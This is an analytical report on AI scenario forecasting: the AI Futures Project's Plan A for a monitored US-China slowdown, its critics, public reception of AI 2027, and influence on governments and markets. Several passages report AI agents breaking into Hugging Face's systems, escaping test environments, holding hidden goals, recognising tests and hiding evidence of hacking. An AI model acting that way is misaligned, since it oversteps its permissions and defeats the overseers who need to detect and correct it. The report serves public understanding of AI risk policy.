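The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) applies this test to the project's own proposal. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through any competing plan in nearly as much depth. In the scenario, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and it arrives in 2040 instead.

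Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The mechanism has six main steps.

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make.
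2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power consumption of data centres. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.
4. Data centres used for research and training publish everything they do. Those that only answer customers' requests keep them private, and slow connections between their chips make them a poor place to train new models.
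5. The governments raise a shared limit on AI capability, stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and use those AI systems to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they trust the AI systems, they give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. AI then advances to superintelligence.

Publishing the research lets outside scientists question a dangerous experiment before it goes further. It also lets companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government controls the most capable AI. Courts and legislatures can use it to check whether a company has trained a popular chatbot to promote its chief executive's political views.

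The team thinks China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a guaranteed tie. The team doesn't recommend going much slower, because treaties tend to collapse. The Iran nuclear deal, for example, barely lasted two years. Countries could also use hidden chips to build dangerous AI in secret, and better hardware would eventually let small groups train it.

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives, which Kokotajlo summarised for Lawfare.

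| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Develops AI as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Develops AI slowly and openly, with inspections | Yes |
| S | Shuts down AI development | Yes |

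Plan C can't gain much time, because the American lead is only about six months. Plan B could gain more but risks starting a war. The choice between Plans A and S is closer. In the launch discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a team member replied to a critic who argued for a complete ban that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The main argument for Plan A is that a ban would probably break down eventually, and countries that had used the time to study AI would be better prepared when it did.

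### What the authors recommend and what they predict

Plan A describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It assumes that the US government acts wisely, while other governments still follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The events after the deal, however, are meant as a forecast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave Plan A an 18 percent chance of happening, up from 15 percent before AI systems escaped their test environments in July. He lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent.

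Recommendation and prediction become harder to tell apart later in the story, because the deal is only the first of many good decisions. In 2033, for example, the US government starts paying every citizen a share of the income from AI, which Congress would have to approve. To explain this new political will, Astral Codex Ten offers the hope that trustworthy AI advisers will improve the decisions of voters and politicians. If they don't, the deal could survive, but much of the prosperity might not reach ordinary people.

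The supplements on takeoff and economics contain the main numerical forecasts. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast. By this rule, if getting from automated research to superintelligence took a year with the chips of 2029, it would take four months with ten times as many chips and about six weeks with a hundred times as many. A secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would take about seven times as long as one with all of them. The team estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

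*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that world output will grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. By 2035 in this scenario, AI does about 85 percent of all work and output doubles every year, according to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. The reasoning is that once machines can do nearly every job, including building more machines, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can produce it. The forecast growth is faster than the roughly 60 percent a year at the top of the range that Epoch AI found with its GATE model.

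The payments to citizens are a useful check on these numbers. They start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten, though ITmedia gives a figure of about $1 million. For 340 million Americans, the higher amount comes to about $540 trillion a year, more than 15 times what the United States produces now. Even if all national income went to the payments, the economy would have to double more than four times to cover them. The comparison is rough because the figures allow for extreme falls in prices, but it suggests that growth would have to speed up soon after a deal in 2029. Slower growth would make the deal harder to sell to voters, who would be giving up faster AI progress for a smaller reward, but it wouldn't weaken the case for avoiding a race.

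### Critics of Plan A and the authors' replies

Semafor, a news site, compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. It also asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity would be a better sales pitch. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and said he hoped savvier people would be inspired by it to write a more compelling plan. Alexander's argument is a better defence against the fairy-tale charge. He argues that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plausible plan is ready, so frightened leaders could adopt the plan even if they were no wiser than before.

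Frightened leaders may choose a different policy, though. One reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked why the US government wouldn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal powers and many voters dislike the companies. This is a serious gap by the project's own standard, because a president who believes superintelligence is close has an obvious incentive to seize it. Nationalisation would also work against the plan's aim of spreading power among many companies.

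The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the scenario reinforces a harmful story about a race with China, and that it should say more plainly that neither country can win a race that ends with both losing control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, but that the team had wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believe. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. Serious American regulation might be easier to pass than a treaty and would make an agreement with China more likely.

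The deal could also make a later race more dangerous. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model influenced a lot of later work, compared the new data centres to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed after several years of building, countries could use the extra chips to race to superintelligence much faster than before. The team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50 percent, or about 6 percent a year.

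The proposed way to enforce the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both countries would have switches that could destroy the new data centres. As a cruder alternative, they could build in exposed places, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could easily seize the other's. This is safer than relying on missiles, but the threat becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend on AI. By 2035, a president who destroyed the data centres could shut down most of the country's work. That may discourage both sides from breaking the deal, or it may convince one of them that the other would never use the switch.

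Publishing all AI research carries a different risk. One critic in the launch discussion thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so inspecting large data centres would no longer help. A team member replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to enforce them (AI Futures Project). The disagreement largely depends on whether such an algorithm exists and can be found without huge experiments. Governments could start with more secrecy and relax it later, but they couldn't recall a published algorithm.

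Timing has become a more immediate problem since July. In November, the project's own forecasters began to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. Alexander estimates that the technology for checking data centres would take one to two years to build. If serious work began today, the technology might not be ready until the end of 2028, and an agreement signed in 2029 would probably come too late. The authors chose 2029 only to give the story a date and want governments to act soon, but acting sooner would force them to rely on cruder inspections.

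### Preparing without betting on one future

All these objections start from the premise that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that premise. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They also argue that policymakers can't simply compromise between this view and the fear of superintelligence, because a measure that helps in one future may do harm in the other.

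Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is nonproliferation, restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. If superintelligence is close, fewer developers may mean fewer chances of disaster. If AI is a normal technology, the same restrictions give a few companies too much power, and society may be badly prepared when a model leaks anyway. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm in many possible futures. Measures that would build it include stronger cyber defences, more openness from developers and better monitoring of AI failures.

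Some of Plan A passes their test. Published research and more competing companies could be useful even if AI progresses slowly. Worldwide chip controls and a limit on AI capability are harder to justify then, because they would delay useful products to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the related complaint that the authors had spent too little time on a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls.

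But resilience only helps in futures from which society can recover. In Take-Off, AI systems with hidden goals already have significant control over critical systems, and better cyber defences may not be enough to remove them. A policy that works in four out of five scenarios can still be inadequate if the fifth is irreversible and reasonably likely. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has accelerated makes such a future harder to dismiss, although it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals and offices will adopt AI.

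Governments can take the resilient measures now and hold the expensive ones until set trigger points are reached. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers. For example, if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any strategy that assumes slow progress. They also advise matching the evidence to the decision, so that security measures respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for signs of job losses.

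A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. In the toy model of automated research, with a speed parameter of 0.1, AI goes from doing half the research to doing all of it in 15 months. A government that needs three years to pass a law would have to start when AI does about 22 percent of the research to finish by the time AI does all of it. In the original example, AI does 20 percent at the beginning of 2027, so it would reach this trigger in mid-March of that year.

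Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They see this as a reason to hurry rather than give up, and want governments to track several indicators continuously because annual reviews would be too slow. Legislators can also save time by passing measures before they are needed. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would automatically trigger a tax on company shares. Parliament could create a similar trigger for emergency powers over AI research and debate the threshold in advance.

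## Presenting scenarios to the public

Governments will find it easier to pass such measures in advance if voters understand the reasons for them. Most people will never read a technical forecast, so some authors also write scenarios for general readers. They must decide how many stories to tell, whether to give dates and probabilities, and how much of their research to show. Choices that make a scenario more memorable can also mislead readers about what its authors believe.

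### Choosing a format

In its 2023 set of five scenarios, the UK's Government Office for Science took nearly the opposite approach to the AI Futures Project. It gave the scenarios equal standing and described each mainly as a picture of the world in 2030, without named characters or probabilities. Sliders show how the scenarios differ, AI-generated images show scenes such as families in a park, and most passages end with a question for policymakers. Few readers would mistake any scenario for a forecast, but five descriptions of the same year are hard to retell. That mattered less because the office was writing mainly for government departments.

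The AI Futures Project told one story in dated episodes. In *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland said that people are more likely to finish a story, and that the danger feels more real in a story than in an abstract argument.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put most of the numbers beside the story. A panel of charts and forecasts updates as the reader scrolls through the months, and technical supplements on separate pages cover subjects such as computing power and the goals AI systems might have. Specialists can check the supplements and readers in a hurry can skip them. But readers can also finish the story without seeing how uncertain its authors were.

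The team invented the name OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. But a post sharing the critique *AGI probably not 2027* points out that the critic took OpenBrain for OpenAI, and that casual readers could easily do the same.

Concrete details also make a story easier to attack. Lifland and his co-authors had to choose particular goals for their AI systems, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He told AXRP that they should probably have included more strange events, since some are bound to happen. But any particular strange event is very unlikely, so each one is easy to criticize. People writing for the public therefore have a reason to make the future look more normal than they expect it to be.

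Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly to show which decisions separate success from disaster, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. The hopeful ending they published therefore depends on luck, and readers who see two buttons at the bottom of a page may not realise this.

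*Slopworld 2035*, a story about the dangers of mediocre AI, is more open about how likely its scenario is. In the story, a corporation buys an architecture firm and replaces 99 percent of its architects with chatbots. The second part lists the present-day trends behind the story, and the third explains why it is very unlikely, though in some ways more plausible than the usual stories of AI doom.

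### How *AI 2027* spread

A few weeks after the release in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members also appeared on programmes with very different audiences, from the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. The response was at about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected.

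A film released in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reached many more people. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. The film's makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but 80,000 Hours later announced that the film had passed 10 million. At the end of 2025 the average view lasted about ten minutes, or 29 percent of the film, which means many viewers can't have reached the end.

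These figures measure how many people the story reached, not what they believed afterwards. The film's makers admitted they had little data on who was watching or whether it changed anyone's behaviour. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the presenter's impression is that *AI 2027* "definitely shifted the vibes" about how soon AGI might arrive. That may be right, but leaders of AI companies were making bold predictions at about the same time, and an impression is not enough to separate the two influences.

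The team had also hoped that readers who disagreed would write their own versions. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quoting Scott Alexander's wish for a story detailed enough to provoke replies. But Lifland, like Kokotajlo, was disappointed by how little good work followed. Lifland guesses that people who come to AI safety through *AI 2027* may have a clearer picture of the danger than other newcomers.

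### The most likely year and the median year

The authors' modal year for superhuman AI, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027. Their median dates, by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031 when the scenario came out. Many readers mistook the modal year for the date when the authors expected superhuman AI, as in The Week's headline *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*

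A small invented forecast, made at the beginning of 2026, shows how the two can differ.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031 | 6% | 71% |
| 2032 or later | 29% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 72 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the last column passes 50 percent. If arrivals from 2032 onwards average 2045, the mean is about 2033. These three dates differ because AGI can arrive at most a year before the peak but could arrive decades after it. A journalist who asks for the "expected" date could reasonably be given any of the three.

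In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story and that AGI might arrive around 2030. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this to mean that the team had abandoned its prediction. On 22 November, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a note added to the top of the website that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

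In January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027, and some compared the old modal (most likely) year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had by then moved about two and a half years, to December 2030, but measuring from the middle of 2027 made the delay look like almost three and a half. The modal year had moved less, to 2028 or 2029. Several journalists also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed Lifland's inputs by default. The team then changed the default.

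There is a good case that the title "AI 2027" was misleading. The website called the story the authors' "best guess", although Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median forecasts later than 2027, and the team later admitted that it had not displayed those medians very prominently. Some readers thought 2029 or 2030 would have been a more honest choice. They also worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, the public would dismiss later warnings.

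In the team's defence, when the scenario came out, 2027 was still the most likely year, and Alexander's introduction disclosed the later median. A story that leaves out unexpected delays also tends to finish before the median date. It can also be worth warning people about a danger that is less likely than not.

The title wasn't false, but the misunderstanding was easy to foresee, because far more people see a title than read an introduction. A subtitle giving the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 would have prevented much of it. The title of the sequel, *AI 2040*, has a similar problem. It refers to the year superintelligence arrives if governments adopt Plan A, which Kokotajlo thinks they probably won't. In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030 until governments agree to slow them down, but someone who knows only the two titles might conclude that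 the team has postponed its forecast by 13 years.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that because experts disagree so persistently about when AGI will arrive, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years. In conversation, three numbers are enough to describe such a distribution. The forecaster in the table could say that there is a little over one chance in four of AGI by the end of 2027, slightly more than an even chance by the end of 2029, and nearly three chances in ten that it takes until 2032 or later.

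### Chinese-language coverage

Chinese-language media changed the scenario's events more than its date. Within days of the report's release, the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper published an article whose timeline omitted every event involving China. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted an excerpt of Patel's interview with Chinese subtitles that ended before the discussion of the race with China and of AI systems with the wrong goals. Several articles gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

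Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu discussed the missing parts openly. Many objected that *AI 2027* made China the antagonist, and some dismissed the scenario as semi-science fiction meant to influence American policy. Others took it seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. One of the most faithful summaries, on a site for programmers, called *AI 2027* a science fiction article, which may have made it safer for the summary's author to mention Taiwan and the theft of American AI models.

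Censorship is an obvious explanation for the omissions, but it's unclear who was responsible. The original website remained accessible in China, so the writers may have made the cuts themselves out of caution, although cuts ordered by an editor or official would look the same. This evidence also comes from only a handful of items, nearly all from the first four days.

The omissions affect the argument as well as the plot. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders find it hard to slow down because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. Readers of the edited timeline would learn that AI might advance dangerously fast, but not why the people in charge let it. One blogger also retold only the race ending, and a Bilibili presenter covered only the slowdown ending. Townend and colleagues warn that once others take up a public narrative, no single person or group controls it, and it can shift away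 from its original purpose. An author can reduce this risk by making sure the most important point is still clear in a summary of a few sentences.

### Marcus's criticism

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called AI 2027 a thriller "crafted to look like science". Marcus had read part of a draft, respected the team and mostly supported the aim of getting people to act, but objected that vivid scenes and interactive graphs made the story more convincing than its evidence justified.

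According to Marcus, the story presents a series of ever more capable AI systems but explains only vaguely how engineers get from one to the next. Where readers might expect to learn how Agent-3 works, they see the president and his advisers getting a briefing on it. Marcus also found a graph in a supplement in which only one of three forecasts gave a superhuman coder at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027. He thought the supplement was thoughtful but complained that its uncertainty never comes through in the story.

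To show how unlikely the dark ending is, Marcus assumes that it requires eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, which gives a probability of 0.05⁸, or about four in 100 billion. The point about long chains of events is fair, but the figure depends on the assumed 5 percent. If each development had a 50 percent chance, the result would be 0.4 percent, and at 80 percent it would be 17 percent. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster and, as in the Linda problem, a detailed story is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates.

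Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the format by arguing that claims about the future are often too vague to be useful, and that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. On AXRP, Lifland said that the team had tried to depict what it thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as misalignment and the government's involvement, while accepting that many of the details were improbable. This is a good answer to the charge that the story is merely fiction, but a weaker one to the complaint about presentation, because readers can't easily tell which parts the team believed and which it added to fill a gap.

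Marcus also argues that frightening stories backfire. If people believe that AGI is close and only today's companies can build it, those companies can raise more money. A story about a race with China also strengthens the hawks in both countries. Marcus wanted the AI Futures Project to consider international cooperation instead, perhaps through a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The group later made a deal with China the centre of *AI 2040*, though the plan is for mutual inspection rather than a joint laboratory.

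### How members of the public responded to the British scenarios

The British government tested its 2023 scenarios on members of the public before publishing them. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, for two workshops. In the first, held in person, participants discussed how important safety, capability, widespread use and constraints on AI were. They then considered the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each scenario before returning to their priorities. In the second, held online, they reviewed the results and discussed who should do what.

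| Scenario | What participants hoped for | What they feared | Did they find it plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Medical advances | Accidents and misuse, including terrorism | Largely; some thought it had already started |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Easier tasks and economic growth | Unemployment and inequality | They thought it inevitable |
| AI "Wild West" | More free time and better health monitoring | Fraud on a large scale | Somewhat, if the government regulated badly |
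| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI assistants and safer driverless cars | Loss of human autonomy | Opinions were mixed |
| AI Disappoints | Avoiding the other scenarios' dangers | Wasted resources | Opinions were divided |

Participants agreed that safety mattered most and that AI should never become more capable at the expense of safety. They also found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios probably contributed to this, since officials had designed them to highlight problems. Facilitators told participants this and reminded them during the session. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

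Participants liked AI Disappoints best, in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. Officials had written it as an unfavourable future, but one participant liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The other four scenarios almost certainly made this one look better. The same people might have preferred Augmented Growth, the economic boom scenario in the 2026 set, but the Government Office for Science included no chapter on public opinion in that edition.

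A study of 32 people can reveal concerns that officials have overlooked, but it can't show how common those concerns are. The study also had no comparison group that discussed AI without the scenarios, or with more hopeful ones. The officials described the exercise as smaller and quicker than they would have liked and recommended a larger one.

### Experiments on persuasion

Psychologists have more rigorously tested the effects of stories about other subjects. In a 2000 study, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock asked people to read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. Across experiments with 69 to 274 participants, those who became more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to its message and noticed fewer false notes in it. Whether they were told the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. If this also applies to AI scenarios, calling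 *AI 2027* fiction will do little to reduce its influence.

In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of many such experiments. They found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs consistent with it, based on 37 results from 7,376 people, and a correlation of 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who received the story agreed with its message more strongly than about 63 percent of those who didn't. The effect is modest and doesn't show that stories persuade people better than arguments do.

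In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms, but it may not apply to detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which take hours to read rather than seconds.

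None of these experiments measured what people believe after reading a long, dated scenario. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, an essay making the same claims, the five British scenarios or an unrelated text. They could ask everyone for the probability of AGI by several dates, immediately and a month later. They could also ask when the authors expected AGI, to see how many readers mistake the modal year for the median. Reliably detecting an effect as large as the one Braddock and Dillard found for beliefs would require about 130 people per group. The difference between a story and an essay is probably smaller. If it were a tenth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 1,600 people per group.

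## Influence on governments and markets

Researchers can randomly assign members of the public to read a scenario, but they can't do that with vice presidents or fund managers. Evidence of influence on people in power comes mostly from their own remarks and from scenario writers. It also mixes four kinds of influence: reading a scenario, citing it, using it in planning, and changing a decision because of it.

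| Kind of influence | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Officials read the scenario | Their own account, ideally with details from the text |
| They cited it | A speech, transcript, report or bill that mentions it |
| They used it in planning | The name of the department and the policy it tested |
| They changed a decision | Drafts from before and after, with reasons for the changes |

Reading a scenario, citing it and changing policy don't always happen in that order. A minister can change a policy after hearing an adviser's summary, without reading the scenario, or cite a scenario to justify a decision already made.

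### Vance's remarks on *AI 2027*

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The paper had come out about seven weeks earlier. According to CNA's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025), they recorded the interview in Rome, where both were attending Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass.

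Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He was more relaxed about jobs, pointing out that the number of bank tellers had grown after the invention of the cash machine.

The interview shows that Vance read the scenario and mentioned it in public, but it is weaker evidence that the scenario changed his mind. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three months later, he treated a pause as an open question. That may be a real shift, but he was also answering a different question in a friendlier setting. His reason for doubting a pause had been common in Washington for years. In July 2025, the White House published an AI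 plan titled *Winning the Race*, so any change in Vance's thinking had no obvious effect on policy.

Introducing Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) count Vance among the millions of readers of *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours made the film about the scenario and has an interest in the story seeming important, but anyone can check the claim about Vance against his own words.

### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

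Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists other witnesses from METR, Apollo Research, Georgetown University and Dragos, a cybersecurity company. The hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

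In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, depending on those systems to explain what was going on. He also warned that misaligned AI would become harder to detect, because AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning reveals less than it used to, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done.

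Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency about the industry. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had spent only six days on site. He also asked for the government to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent.

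His rule of thumb is that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, which implies that this fivefold cut would slow research by slightly more than half. But the companies would keep building data centres. If their total computing power tripled every year (an invented figure), research would have as much computing power as before in about a year and a half, even at 10 percent of the total. Unlike Plan A, neither request needs China's agreement.

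Kokotajlo mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor *AI 2040* in his five-minute statement. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small non-profit. Writing scenarios probably helped him get the invitation, but so would having worked at OpenAI, whose agents caused the incident.

The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, drew a different lesson from that incident. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to hold companies responsible for damage instead of talking about "the end of the world", and planned a bill to make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. A year earlier, the AI Futures Project had used liability as its main example of a policy that would not stop a race to superintelligence. Hawley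 had outlined the bill in a newspaper the day before the hearing, so the testimony can't have inspired it.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Disclosure had more support, and several senators backed a call by METR's president, Chris Painter, for more public reporting of AI incidents. But the hearing closed without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Kokotajlo soon repeated his call for transparency and a slower pace to New York's city council. Representatives of four AI companies testified there under oath, according to *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

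If Congress passes a law on reporting incidents, historians will struggle to tell how much *AI 2027* contributed. Painter and Kokotajlo made similar requests on the same afternoon, after a break-in that had alarmed senators on its own. Kokotajlo became slightly more optimistic about Plan A after AI systems escaped their test environments, which suggests that he also expects incidents to prompt governments to act.

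### Use in government planning

The clearest claim that officials have used AI scenarios in planning comes from Britain. In June 2026, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote that the 2023 scenarios had since been used "across government" to stress-test policies and explore AI's effects. The Government Office for Science, which is well placed to know because it offers to help departments apply the scenarios, says they are in regular demand.

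However, the office also wrote the scenarios. McLean's statement does not identify a department, policy or result, so it would be accurate whether a department had rewritten a bill or held one workshop. The update is modest further evidence, because officials seldom rewrite a document nobody wants. Britain's technology department and its AI Security Institute helped with the new set, which shows that they thought it worth their time but not that they have tested anything against it.

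The office now wants the whole government to use the scenarios as a baseline. Departments' plans would then be easier to compare, but they would also share the scenarios' omissions, such as a future in which AI is very capable but little used.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios to help policymakers, especially in Europe, test their plans. In one ending, the European Union responds to a wave of AI-assisted hacking by turning its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, into a police force with emergency powers. An official in Brussels could reasonably ask whether ENISA needs some of those powers before such attacks happen. The Centre hopes policymakers will use its scenarios this way, but that isn't evidence that any have. The Canadian workshop with the Privy Council Office involved officials directly, though their attendance doesn't show that they changed any plans.

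Sarma and colleagues say decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because a forecast doesn't show how their decisions would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell from this whether a new law would cut the chance to 10 percent or leave it at 20. The RAND team recommends asking how the forecast would change under different policies. It also thinks such planning rarely happens unless senior officials organise it.

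British officials could measure the effect of their scenarios at little cost. If 40 policy teams asked for a workshop, officials could choose 20 at random to go first, then ask outside reviewers to compare all 40 teams' draft policies before the rest attend. Every team would have seen the same news and met the same lobbyists, so a clear difference between the two groups would probably come from the workshops. Without such a comparison, officials have to rely on what participants say, and people who found a workshop useless have little reason to send feedback.

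### The Citrini scenario and the fall in share prices

Investors react faster than governments, and their decisions show up publicly in prices. On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak, even though AI works extremely well.

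The crisis comes from a feedback loop. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend some of the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Those workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff to protect their profits. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and competition from people like her lowers other drivers' pay. Meanwhile, AI agents find the cheapest delivery service and avoid credit card fees, which ruins businesses that relied on customers' habits. Software companies then default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt that well-paid borrowers can repay their mortgages.

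Share prices fell the next day. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* gives the falls in the main indices, and Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) gives IBM's. The other figures come from The Edge Singapore and Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026).

| Index or company | Fall on Monday 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 1.7% (822 points) |
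| Nasdaq Composite | 1.1% |
| S&P 500 | 1% |
| IBM | 13.2% |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler | More than 9% each |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% each |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | At least 4% each |

IBM's fall, the largest, has another good explanation. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks and governments use on IBM's computers. Reuters attributes the fall to that announcement. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) describes the day's falls as part of a series in technology shares that began when Anthropic released a set of workplace tools on 30 January.

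The economist Paul Krugman points out that the Supreme Court had also just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, that Trump had responded with new ones, and that investors feared an attack on Iran. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he compares the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the economy and possible war. He thinks the essay may have contributed to the fall.

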